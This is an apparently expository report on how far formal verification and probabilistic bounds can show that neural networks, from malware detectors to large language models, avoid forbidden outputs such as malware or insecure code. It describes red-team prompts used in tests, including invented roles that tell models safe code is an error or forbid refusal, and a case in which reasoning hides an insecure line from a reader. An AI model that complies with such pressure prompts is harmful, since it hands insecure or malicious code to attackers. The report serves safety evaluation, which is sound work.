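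A developer could instead cover additions of any size by requiring that adding content to a file never lowers its "malicious" score. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such a query, and the 2026 competition already included a benchmark of this type for ACAS Xu. But the detector could no longer treat the presence of any content as evidence that a file is safe. It couldn't lower a file's score for containing a trusted company's signature, for example, because a malware author can add a signature too. The guarantee also wouldn't cover packing, which removes content as well as adding it.

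A certificate can also help in assessing a new file. Suppose the detector labels the file benign and certifies that label for up to 130 edits. Then the detector would label every file within 130 edits of it benign too, so the new file can't be a copy, made with 130 or fewer edits, of malware the detector would have caught. It may still be malware that the detector can't recognise even in its original form.

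### Files that the proofs leave out

Every proof in the 2024 study starts from a file in the collection. VeriVITAL's *Malware Detection*, a tutorial based on the study, dates the BODMAS files to between August 2019 and September 2020. They include 581 malware families, with 29,972 trojans (malware disguised as useful software) but only 821 pieces of ransomware. The proofs cover a file from a family that appeared in 2021 only if it lies within the allowed distance of a tested file. The family classifiers assign every file one of 25 names and have no output for an unrecognised file.

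The tested regions are also extremely small. If only the 39 discrete and continuous features are considered, and each can change by 0.1% of its range in either direction, a region spans at most 0.2% of each feature's range. One hundred such regions fill at most about one part in 10¹⁰³ of the space. Most of that space contains no real files, so the problem is less severe than this fraction implies, but there is no reason to expect the next piece of malware to fall in one of the regions.

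For these small networks, a verifier can check in about a second whether the detector's answer stays the same throughout a region around any new file. The check can't show whether the answer is right, because that would require the correct label, which nobody has for a new file.

Known files can have wrong labels too. If someone labelled a piece of spyware "benign" and the network learned that label, a valid proof could guarantee that the network also classifies close variants of the spyware as benign.

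Finally, the property concerns only the numbers that enter the network. For BODMAS, a separate program reads each file and computes its 2,381 features. If a file is packed, those features may describe little except the packing, and an error in the program could give the network the wrong numbers. The code that runs the network can also be faulty. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes 912 test problems for verifiers that check such code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The BODMAS detectors are within that size, with at most about 38,000, but the largest MalBeWare network is nine times as big.

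## Why the proofs do not carry over to general language models

A malware detector reads a file once and produces two scores, and the property to be proved is a comparison of those scores. A language model that writes a program runs once for every token, and each token it picks becomes part of its next input. Some of the obstacles this creates come from scale, and more memory or tighter bounds would reduce them, but others would remain even for a tiny language model.

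### Size

The number of parameters alone doesn't make every language model too large to verify. VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition, has 138 million parameters, more than the 124 million in the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. VGG-16 is also the largest of the 44 networks in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), with 13.6 million neurons. Newer language models are far larger. Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16.

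Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) say in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that memory is the practical limit. Standard verifiers keep all the weights and all the coefficients of their linear bounds on one graphics processor. At four bytes each, 70 billion weights take 280 gigabytes, while the newest processor the competition offers has 24 gigabytes of memory.

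The coefficients can take even more space than the weights. GPT-2 turns each token into 768 numbers, so a 100-token prompt becomes 76,800 numbers. A verifier that stores one coefficient for every pair of an input number and a number in a later layer needs 5.9 billion coefficients, or about 24 gigabytes, for that layer alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread this load over several processors with techniques that developers already use to train large models.

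### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, which the network uses to average information from the tokens.

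Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. If one factor is 1 + x and the other is 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1, each lies between 0 and 2, so interval bounds allow a product of up to 4. The true product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. A single attention score in GPT-2 adds 64 products, and the errors in their bounds add up. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives these products as a reason transformers are extremely difficult to verify. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) bounds them with adjustable linear functions, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts its lower line for a ReLU.

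The verifier also loses precision on softmax if it doesn't use the fact that the weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights. The first lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first is always larger than the second. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3. The first is therefore always larger than the second by at least 0.2.

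Transformers also normalise each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. If the verifier's range for the standard deviation reaches down to 0.01, its bound on a value between −1 and 1 can grow to 100. But no entry of a normalised vector with 768 entries can exceed √767, about 27.7, before the network applies its learned scaling. Zhang and colleagues use this limit to stop the bounds from growing indefinitely. The limit is the same for every input, so when a verifier has to fall back on it, starting with a small region does not make the bound any tighter.

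All of these errors grow with depth. If each layer widened the range by a factor of 1.5, the range would grow 130-fold over the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and about 8 × 10¹⁶-fold over 96 layers.

The competition's vision transformers show how much smaller verified networks are when they use attention. These image classifiers have two or three layers, three parallel attention computations in each layer, and at most 76,000 parameters. Their creators deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual normalisation with one that, after training, only multiplies and adds fixed numbers. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved is that the answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs on this benchmark are for harder images than average, because the creators had already removed those for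 which a simple method could prove the property.

Researchers are working on verifying larger transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (September 2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes used to enclose a network's possible values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That may well happen for properties such as "the next token stays the same", but a larger verifier would still face the differences of kind.

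### Regions that contain only one prompt

Bound propagation needs a continuous region of inputs, but prompts are separate strings. Researchers instead vary the vectors that represent the tokens. Zhang and colleagues did this for all of GPT-2 small. They let every entry of every vector change by up to a small amount and tried to prove that the most probable next token stays the same. They know of no earlier verification of a language model of this size from input to output.

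The changes they allow, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region contains infinitely many points, but the only one a user can type is the original prompt. Running the model once on that prompt would show the most probable next token without any verifier. The proof is useful for its intended purpose, showing how stable the model's internal workings are, but it doesn't establish the most probable next token for any other prompt.

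These results also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling and then multiply by a safety factor of 2. They call the results sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. But sampling can miss the point where the error is largest, so the results are weaker than strict proofs. For a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search found no failure in 90.9%. The method took about 45 minutes per sample.

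A region large enough to include other prompts is much harder to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a region that spans all the synonyms of each word in a sentence. Current verifiers can't carry such a region through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's most probable next token in 21% of cases. Better bounds wouldn't help in those cases, because the model is not locally robust.

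An image classifier should still label a picture "dog" when one pixel changes, but a language model can change its next token without making a mistake, because there are many good ways to continue a sentence. The model can therefore fail local robustness without ever writing malware, or pass it and still write malware in reply to every harmful prompt.

Adding or deleting a word shifts the position of every later token, so many methods allow only replacements. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) introduces a verifier that tracks positions and can handle changes in length. Users must still specify which changes it should consider, and nobody can list every way to ask for malware.

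### An output built over many steps

A classifier has one possible answer per class, but a language model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of L tokens, the tree has about V^L ends. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the tree's size doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A model with a thousand parameters and the same vocabulary would have an equally large tree, so using a smaller model wouldn't remove this obstacle.

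A verifier could treat the whole process of generating text as a single deep network. If GPT-2 small writes 1,000 tokens, this network has 12,000 layers, with a choice of token after every twelfth. These choices are a problem for bound propagation because a tiny change in two tokens' scores can change which one is chosen. When the bounds leave two tokens possible, the verifier has to follow both. If two candidates remained at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, paths to check.

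For a model with a narrow task, the tree of possible outputs can be small enough to check. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a GPT-2-type model that reads the description of a part and writes an ordered list of operations. The method turns the model's choices for one input into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. An existing program then checks the chain against formal requirements. Repeating this for each input gives the share of inputs that meet the requirements. A general language model accepts far too many prompts to check each one this way.

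*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) replaces the transformer with a simpler machine that has a fixed number of states and reads one token at a time. This machine can handle strings of any length, but it only approximates the transformer, and the formal guarantees cover a restricted architecture. Even a small approximation error could hide a rare forbidden output, and one such output is enough to disprove the claim that the model never produces any.

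### Why "never" is false under random sampling

At each step, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)).

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the special token that ends it, so it is positive too. A model that samples from these probabilities can therefore write any text that fits within its length limit, including malware, in response to any prompt. If F contains even one such text, the property is false, so no verifier can prove it.

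The probability of a particular text may be extremely small. Suppose the scores at each step differ by at most 40 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each token then has a probability of at least exp(−40)/32,000, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²². A text of 100 tokens has a probability of at least 10⁻²¹⁸⁸, and an event with a probability that low will never be seen.

Whether "never" is true for practical purposes depends on the total probability of all the texts in F, not on the probability of any single one. If a model gives each token of a 300-token program a probability of 0.9, the whole program has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Yet nearly every text the model writes could be some other version of the same malware.

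This total can be large enough to matter. Suppose a model answering a request for malware starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.999 and "Sure" with probability 0.001, and writes the malware whenever it starts with "Sure". A million such requests would produce about 1,000 malicious programs. Nazeri and colleagues write that training models to behave as people intend makes harmful outputs less likely but rarely reduces their probability to exactly zero.

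Rounding makes the mathematical argument slightly inexact. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−104) rounds to zero, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. Nobody designed this as a safety measure, and the probability may not be zero when another program runs the same model. A decoding program can also set a token's probability to zero deliberately, which a later section discusses.

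### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest probability, so each prompt has exactly one answer. The claim that the model never produces a forbidden output can then be true, and it has the same form as for a classifier. But there are still too many prompts to run one by one, and each answer still depends on many decoding steps.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) suggests that no general shortcut exists. It proves that a certification problem is NP-complete for one fixed transformer with a deterministic decoder. In each instance of the problem, the prompts all begin with the same text and end with a string of zeros and ones of a set length. Only the starting text, the length of the string and the limit on the answer's length vary between instances, whereas in the earlier hardness proof for ReLU networks,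 the network itself changed with the problem. Fixing the network in advance therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, although this transformer was built for the proof and real models may be easier to certify.

Even a valid proof for greedy decoding could be misleading. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.51 and "Sure" has 0.49, greedy decoding always refuses, while random sampling starts with "Sure" almost half the time. Rounding also matters, because when two tokens have nearly equal scores, another machine may pick the other one, and everything after that token can differ.

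### Cutting off improbable tokens

Many programs remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method makes some texts impossible to generate, so it could again be true that a model never produces a forbidden output.

With p = 0.95, the program in the earlier example would keep only "Sorry", because the probability of "Sorry", 0.999, exceeds 0.95. But if an attacker reworded the request so that "Sorry" fell to 0.94 and "Sure" rose to 0.06, the program would keep both. A proof would have to show that, for every allowed prompt, the program removes at least one token of each text in F. With k = 50, up to 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, texts of 100 tokens remain possible for each prompt.

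These settings are part of the function f, so a certificate has to specify them. One common setting is the temperature. The program divides all the scores by this number before applying softmax, and a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more probable. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled the same model on the same prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose these settings and turn off a cut-off that a proof relies on.

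### Proofs based on how a network works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network compute. A correct explanation of a network might make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest. These transformers have a single attention-only layer and no normalisation.

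If each list has four numbers and each number has 64 possible values, someone can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 16.8 million lists. If attention focuses on the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check how strongly attention prefers the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, and bound how much everything else could disturb the result. The paper found that more detailed explanations made proofs more efficient, and that a tight bound is a sign of a faithful explanation.

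The main obstacle was what the paper calls structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the leftover differences follow no pattern. The proof must assume the worst about each difference, and these worst cases compound. One suggested remedy is to assume a typical case instead, but that would produce a well-founded estimate rather than a proof. The proofs also establish only a minimum accuracy, so a network proven right on at least 99% of inputs could still produce a forbidden output on the rest.

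Later work on real language models proves more limited statements. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect repeated tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to certify that each head keeps its main focus when the vectors change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. The original explanation was correct for the prompts as written, but it was much less stable for the second head.

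Ladner and Althoff examine a more basic problem. Many explanations describe a simpler stand-in for part of the model, and the stand-in can be wrong. In their example, a safety auditor blocks a request after seeing features related to growing a pathogen. After a small change in wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. Verification-aware training reduced the certified gap between GPT-2 and one such stand-in by about 90%. Even then, they could certify only two or three of the 20 strongest features as surviving such changes. A proof that a model writes no malware would need an explanation of everything that could lead it to do so.

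### How far these proofs are from "writes no malware"

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value | The class stays the same |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values | The class stays the same |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | One prompt, with slightly shifted vectors | The next token stays the same, given a sampled error estimate |
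| Largest-number transformer | One layer | All lists of K numbers | Accuracy is at least a certain value |
| General language model | Billions | Every prompt | No answer of any permitted length is malware |

The first four statements concern a single answer or a single token. One token can't be malware, so even a next-token proof for every prompt would not establish the last statement. That would also require a definition of malware that a verifier can use. If verifiers could handle networks 500 times as large, only the gap in the second column would close.

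### Test results for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models publish test results instead of proofs in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. One common measure is the share of malicious coding requests that the model refuses.

If a model refuses all 150 requests in such a test, and those requests are a random sample of the ones it will receive, the 3/n bound applies again, and the model complies with fewer than about 2% of requests, with 95% confidence. A model that writes malware on one attempt in 1,000 would still pass the test 86% of the time, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rarer behaviour, like the break-ins that Anthropic found in its test runs, is even easier to miss.

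Attackers also don't draw their requests at random from the developer's test set. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* counts more than 400 papers on attacks on language models between 2023 and 2025, and more than 200 on defences. A test can include only attacks that its designers know or can find. The paper also notes that most defences, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), have no provable guarantees.

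A refusal rate can still show that one model is safer than another on the same requests. A single malicious program is enough to refute a claim of "never". But test results depend on the oracle that labels the answers and on chance. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that two runs of the same evaluation can lead to different conclusions about a model's safety, because each run samples different answers.

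## Bounding the chance of a forbidden output for a given prompt

A language model that samples from its full token probabilities can write any text that fits its length limit, so nobody can prove that it never writes malware. It may still be possible to prove that it rarely does. For a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, let p be the probability that the response is forbidden. The goal is then to prove that p is below some limit, such as one in a million, rather than zero. As before, an oracle stands in for F, so these bounds don't cover malware that the oracle misses.

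### Counting samples

The simplest method is to send the prompt to the model n times and count the forbidden responses. Suppose there are none. If the true probability is p, the chance of n acceptable responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny unless p is small. Nazeri and colleagues turn this into bounds with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. It gives a lower and an upper limit that enclose the true value of p with a chosen confidence. If α is the accepted chance of error and all n responses are acceptable, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

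1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

At this value of p, the probability of n acceptable responses in a row is α/2. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, so if 1,000 responses in a row are acceptable, p is at most about 0.53%. The 3/n rule from earlier follows from the same reasoning at 95% confidence, but it uses all of α for the upper limit instead of half.

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many samples. For a bound of one in a million, a developer needs about 5.3 million responses, none of them forbidden. If each response is a program of 1,000 tokens, the model has to write 5.3 billion tokens to establish that bound for one prompt.

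More testing can also make the bound worse. If the 1,001st response is forbidden, the upper limit rises from 0.53% to about 0.74%, and the lower limit from 0 to 0.0005%. The interval can also miss the true value by chance. A developer who computes a 99% interval for each of 1,000 prompts should expect up to ten of the intervals to miss.

### Exploring the tree of responses

Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the exact probability of any given response, but sampling doesn't use these probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, uses them to get bounds that don't depend on which responses happen to be sampled.

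BEAVER also uses branch and bound, but it branches on the tokens of the response instead of the signs of ReLUs. It starts from the empty response, which has probability 1. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token, and each token starts a branch. BEAVER then repeatedly picks the most probable open branch. If the branch is a partial response, BEAVER runs the model again and splits it into one branch for each possible next token. If it is a finished response, the oracle labels it acceptable or forbidden, and BEAVER closes the branch.

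Splitting a branch divides its probability among its continuations, so the probabilities of all the branches always add up to 1. Suppose BEAVER has confirmed acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.85 and forbidden ones with a total of 0.05, which leaves 0.10 in open branches. Then p is between 0.05, if everything still open turns out to be acceptable, and 0.15, if it all turns out to be forbidden. Bounds calculated this way are valid whenever the user stops the search.

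Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability P of an acceptable response, so we convert their figures to the chance of a forbidden output with p = 1 − P. They illustrate the method with a toy model that answers a request to list all files in a folder. The oracle forbids any response that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of a file with user accounts. BEAVER stops when no open branch has a probability above the tolerance, which is 0.08 here. The table shows the steps that change the bounds.

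| Response that the oracle labels | Its probability | Label | p is at least | p is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Acceptable | 0 | 0.70 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Acceptable | 0 | 0.52 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Acceptable | 0 | 0.42 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Forbidden | 0.09 | 0.42 |

This takes eight runs of the model. The bounds are still far apart because many improbable responses, with a total probability of 0.33, remain open. The oracle could label partial responses, because a response that begins with `rm` or `chmod` is forbidden whatever follows. The model begins with `rm` with probability 0.12 and with `chmod` with probability 0.05, so labeling these partial responses would save three runs and raise the lower bound to 0.17.

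No other search order reaches the tolerance in fewer runs. Any method that splits one branch per run has to split every branch whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER splits only those. It can reach them all without splitting any others because a partial response is never more probable than its own beginning, so every branch leading to one above the tolerance is also above it. The probabilities of partial responses of a given length can't add up to more than 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed a tolerance of 0.001. For responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs.

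A real vocabulary can have about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable ones at each split. It still counts the probability of the discarded tokens as open, which widens the bounds slightly but keeps them correct.

### Tests on insecure code

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The three tasks, with 300 prompts each, were leaking private email addresses, writing toxic text and writing insecure code. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that p is above 0.10 and safe if it proved that p is at most 0.10. All other prompts were undecided.

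For insecure code, each prompt contains part of a real C or C++ file, cut off just before a line with a known security flaw, and the model writes up to 32 more tokens. Typical flaws include copying data without checking that it fits into memory and writing a password into the code. The oracle is a static analyser that uses 26 text patterns and 38 rules about code structure.

For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a second verifier that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are just as trustworthy, so the test measures only how quickly each method finds the responses that matter.

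| Model | Risky (BEAVER) | Safe (BEAVER) | Open (BEAVER) | Risky (sampling) | Safe (sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 85 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 95 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 80 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 95 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 130 | 21 |

BEAVER certified 592 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as risky, about 1.2 times as many as sampling did. It used about 1,100 runs per prompt on average, with a cap of 2,500, and took about two minutes. For toxic text, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. For email addresses, which are short, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

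Wadhwa and colleagues put an adversarial instruction in front of every request to provoke bad behaviour. In one, they told the model that it produces deliberately vulnerable code for a software-testing tool and that safe code counts as an error. The table therefore doesn't show how often the models write insecure code for ordinary programmers. It also doesn't measure malware, because a program with an unchecked copy may be honest work that an attacker can later exploit, while ransomware may contain no such flaw.

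The bounds are exact only for the probabilities computed by the software that runs the model, and these can vary slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a test with identical settings, this variation changed the verdict for between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts.

### Why few prompts could be certified safe

BEAVER certified only 14% of the insecure-code cases as safe and left 46% undecided. It certified about 15% of the toxic-text cases and 43% of the email-address cases as safe.

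Proving that a prompt is safe takes more work than proving that it is risky. BEAVER can show that a prompt is risky by finding forbidden responses with a total probability just above 0.10, and a handful may be enough. To show that a prompt is safe, it must find acceptable responses with a total probability of at least 0.90, and these may be spread over thousands of wordings. Even a model that always refuses can be hard to certify, because it can refuse in many ways. In a separate test on toxic requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, had decided to refuse in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe.

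Lowering the tolerance allows more prompts to be certified as safe but requires more runs. For Qwen3-4B, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of insecure-code prompts certified as safe from 24 to 93 and the average number of runs from about 220 to 6,100.

Sampling settings make a bigger difference, because a low temperature or a cut-off concentrates the probability on fewer responses. Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B on the same 300 insecure-code prompts under several settings.

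| Settings | Risky | Safe | Open | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.75 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 894 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 305 |
| Greedy decoding | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 |

A company that runs the model on its own computers can fix the decoding settings and report the better figures. For a model that anyone can download, only the first row is very useful, and even that row doesn't apply if someone raises the temperature above 1. At least 18 prompts that are risky at temperature 1 count as safe under greedy decoding.

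A limit of 0.10 is also a loose standard for calling a prompt "safe". If p is exactly 0.10, someone who sends the same prompt seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one forbidden response. With a stricter limit, BEAVER would leave more prompts undecided. To prove that p is at most 0.001, it would have to confirm acceptable responses with a total probability of at least 0.999, but in the insecure-code tests the discarded tokens alone had a total probability of about 0.024.

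The most serious restriction for malware is length. Suppose a model gives every token of a program a probability of 0.9, which is unusually predictable. After 66 tokens, the partial program has a probability below 0.001, and BEAVER stops following it. A program of several hundred tokens would never reach the oracle. If every response were that long and the oracle could judge only finished programs, BEAVER would report that p lies between 0 and 1, a vacuous bound that is true but gives no information. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows very rapidly as responses get longer, and they name longer responses as the natural next step.

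Models that reason before answering are also harder to bound because their reasoning may run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts and used BEAVER only on the answer that follows each chain. The bound on the answer is exact for that chain, but p for the whole prompt also depends on the chains they didn't sample. They also found that someone reading the reasoning could miss the risk. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the oracle, yet BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 80 of these cases. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added.

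### Lower bounds for very rare responses

BEAVER follows the most probable branches first, so it reaches very improbable forbidden responses late or not at all. Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree in a different order, looking only for forbidden responses and giving up on an upper bound. The total probability of the separate forbidden branches they find is a lower bound on p, however they find them.

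To find such branches quickly, they steer the search using a direction in which the model's internal vectors differ between harmful and harmless responses. They collect 64 responses of each kind to the prompt from an unrestricted language model, feed them to the model under test, and record its internal vectors. The direction is the average vector for the harmful group minus the average for the harmless group. The search then prefers partial responses that are fairly probable and whose vectors point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds a weaker bound, but the bound is still correct because it is computed from the unaltered model's probabilities.

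If the oracle flags a partial response, it must also flag every possible continuation. The whole probability of that branch then counts towards the lower bound as soon as the partial response is flagged. A check against a list of forbidden words has this property, but a test for working malware may not, because later lines can disable the harmful part.

In one experiment close to the subject of malware, the prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for Python packages for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the oracle flagged the names of three tools. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no forbidden response and gave an upper limit on p of about 9% at 95% confidence. The steered search proved that p is at least 4 × 10⁻²⁸ at temperature 0.2 and at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ at temperature 1.0 with top-k 20. At the higher temperature, the upper limit is about two million times the lower limit, and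 p could be anywhere between them.

Even a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁸ is informative here, because Nazeri and colleagues kept only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step. That cut-off could have made a harmful response impossible, and the bound shows that it didn't. The search also returns the harmful responses it finds, which developers can use for further training. For a prompt about an explosive, it found an odd token, "IAA", that was always among the ten most probable but that the model rarely chose. When the model did choose it, a harmful answer followed. A few dozen random samples would almost certainly have missed this.

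A lower bound on p can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but never that it is safe. If someone proves that p is at least 0.2, nobody should release the model without a safeguard. But if the proven bound is only 10⁻⁸, p may still be 0.5, because the branches that the search didn't visit may also lead to forbidden outputs. For Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, the search returned a lower bound of 0, which is uninformative because p is at least 0 for every prompt.

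Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 insecure-code prompts for each of two models. The steered search certified 12 prompts as risky for the first model and 13 for the second, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. The steered search was not designed to certify prompts as safe, so it certified none. The test somewhat favours BEAVER, because Wadhwa and colleagues implemented the steered search themselves and tested whether p is above 0.10, while the steered search was designed for probabilities millions of times smaller.

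### From one prompt to many

A bound on p covers a single prompt, and changing one word requires a new calculation. To assess many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues define a probability distribution over prompts, draw a random sample and run BEAVER on each sampled prompt. They then use the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution.

For insecure code, the distribution contains 4,096 prompts, each combining one of 32 unfinished programs with an adversarial instruction. A generator builds the instructions from a fixed set of invented roles and sentences that add pressure, such as an order not to refuse. With 95% confidence, at least 27% of these prompts are risky for each of the five models, and at least 46% are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. For email addresses, the share is at least 42% for each model. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers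 could publish such figures with their open models, so others can recompute them for the prompts they expect.

For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the interval of 29% to 40% covers only the share of prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky. The true share could be higher than 40%, because the 143 open prompts may be risky too. An upper limit on the true share comes from the number of prompts certified as safe, which was 54 out of 300. The same method shows that at least about 14% of the distribution is safe, so the true share of risky prompts is between 29% and about 86%.

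### Estimating rare outputs

If forbidden outputs are very rare across a distribution of prompts, a random sample of those prompts may not produce any. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 with only 65,536 runs of the model. In their setting, the model uses greedy decoding and the output is a single token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt.

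One approach is importance sampling. Suppose the forbidden token appears exactly when the prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. The researcher samples instead from an altered distribution in which half of the prompts contain the word, so about 500 of 1,000 samples produce the forbidden token. To correct for the word being more common, the researcher gives each of those samples a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to choose which words to make more common. If no sampled prompt triggers the token, the estimate is zero.

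The other approach doesn't need such a prompt. It records the model's internal vector for each sampled prompt, splits every vector into two parts, and combines each first part with each second part. The 65,536 real vectors yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the forbidden token. The estimate is valid only if the two parts vary independently, which nobody has proved.

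Wu and Hilton used tiny models, with one, two or four layers, so they could check their results by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities. Importance sampling was more accurate than the method using artificial vectors, and both did better than plain sampling. But they tested only prompts whose tokens are drawn independently. They also point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

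*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines where these estimates go wrong. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returns zero. Wu and Hilton corrected such zeros before scoring the methods, but their correction uses the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. The artificial vectors tend to give estimates that are too high. Parulekar and Liu propose another method that approaches the rare event in stages. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the cases left by the one before, the event has a probability of one in a million, but no stage has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. On small models, this method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the method using artificial vectors could score better because it tends to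 overestimate. The staged method depends on a fitted model of the internal vectors, so its result is also an estimate without a guarantee.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study full-sized models and consider the worst prompt instead of the average one. They compute p for each prompt in a small test set and forecast the highest p among many more prompts from the same source. The forecast assumes that, when p is written as a power of ten, the exponent of the highest p shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the highest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the highest p will be about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and about 0.017 among 100,000. The actual method transforms the values so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits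 a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

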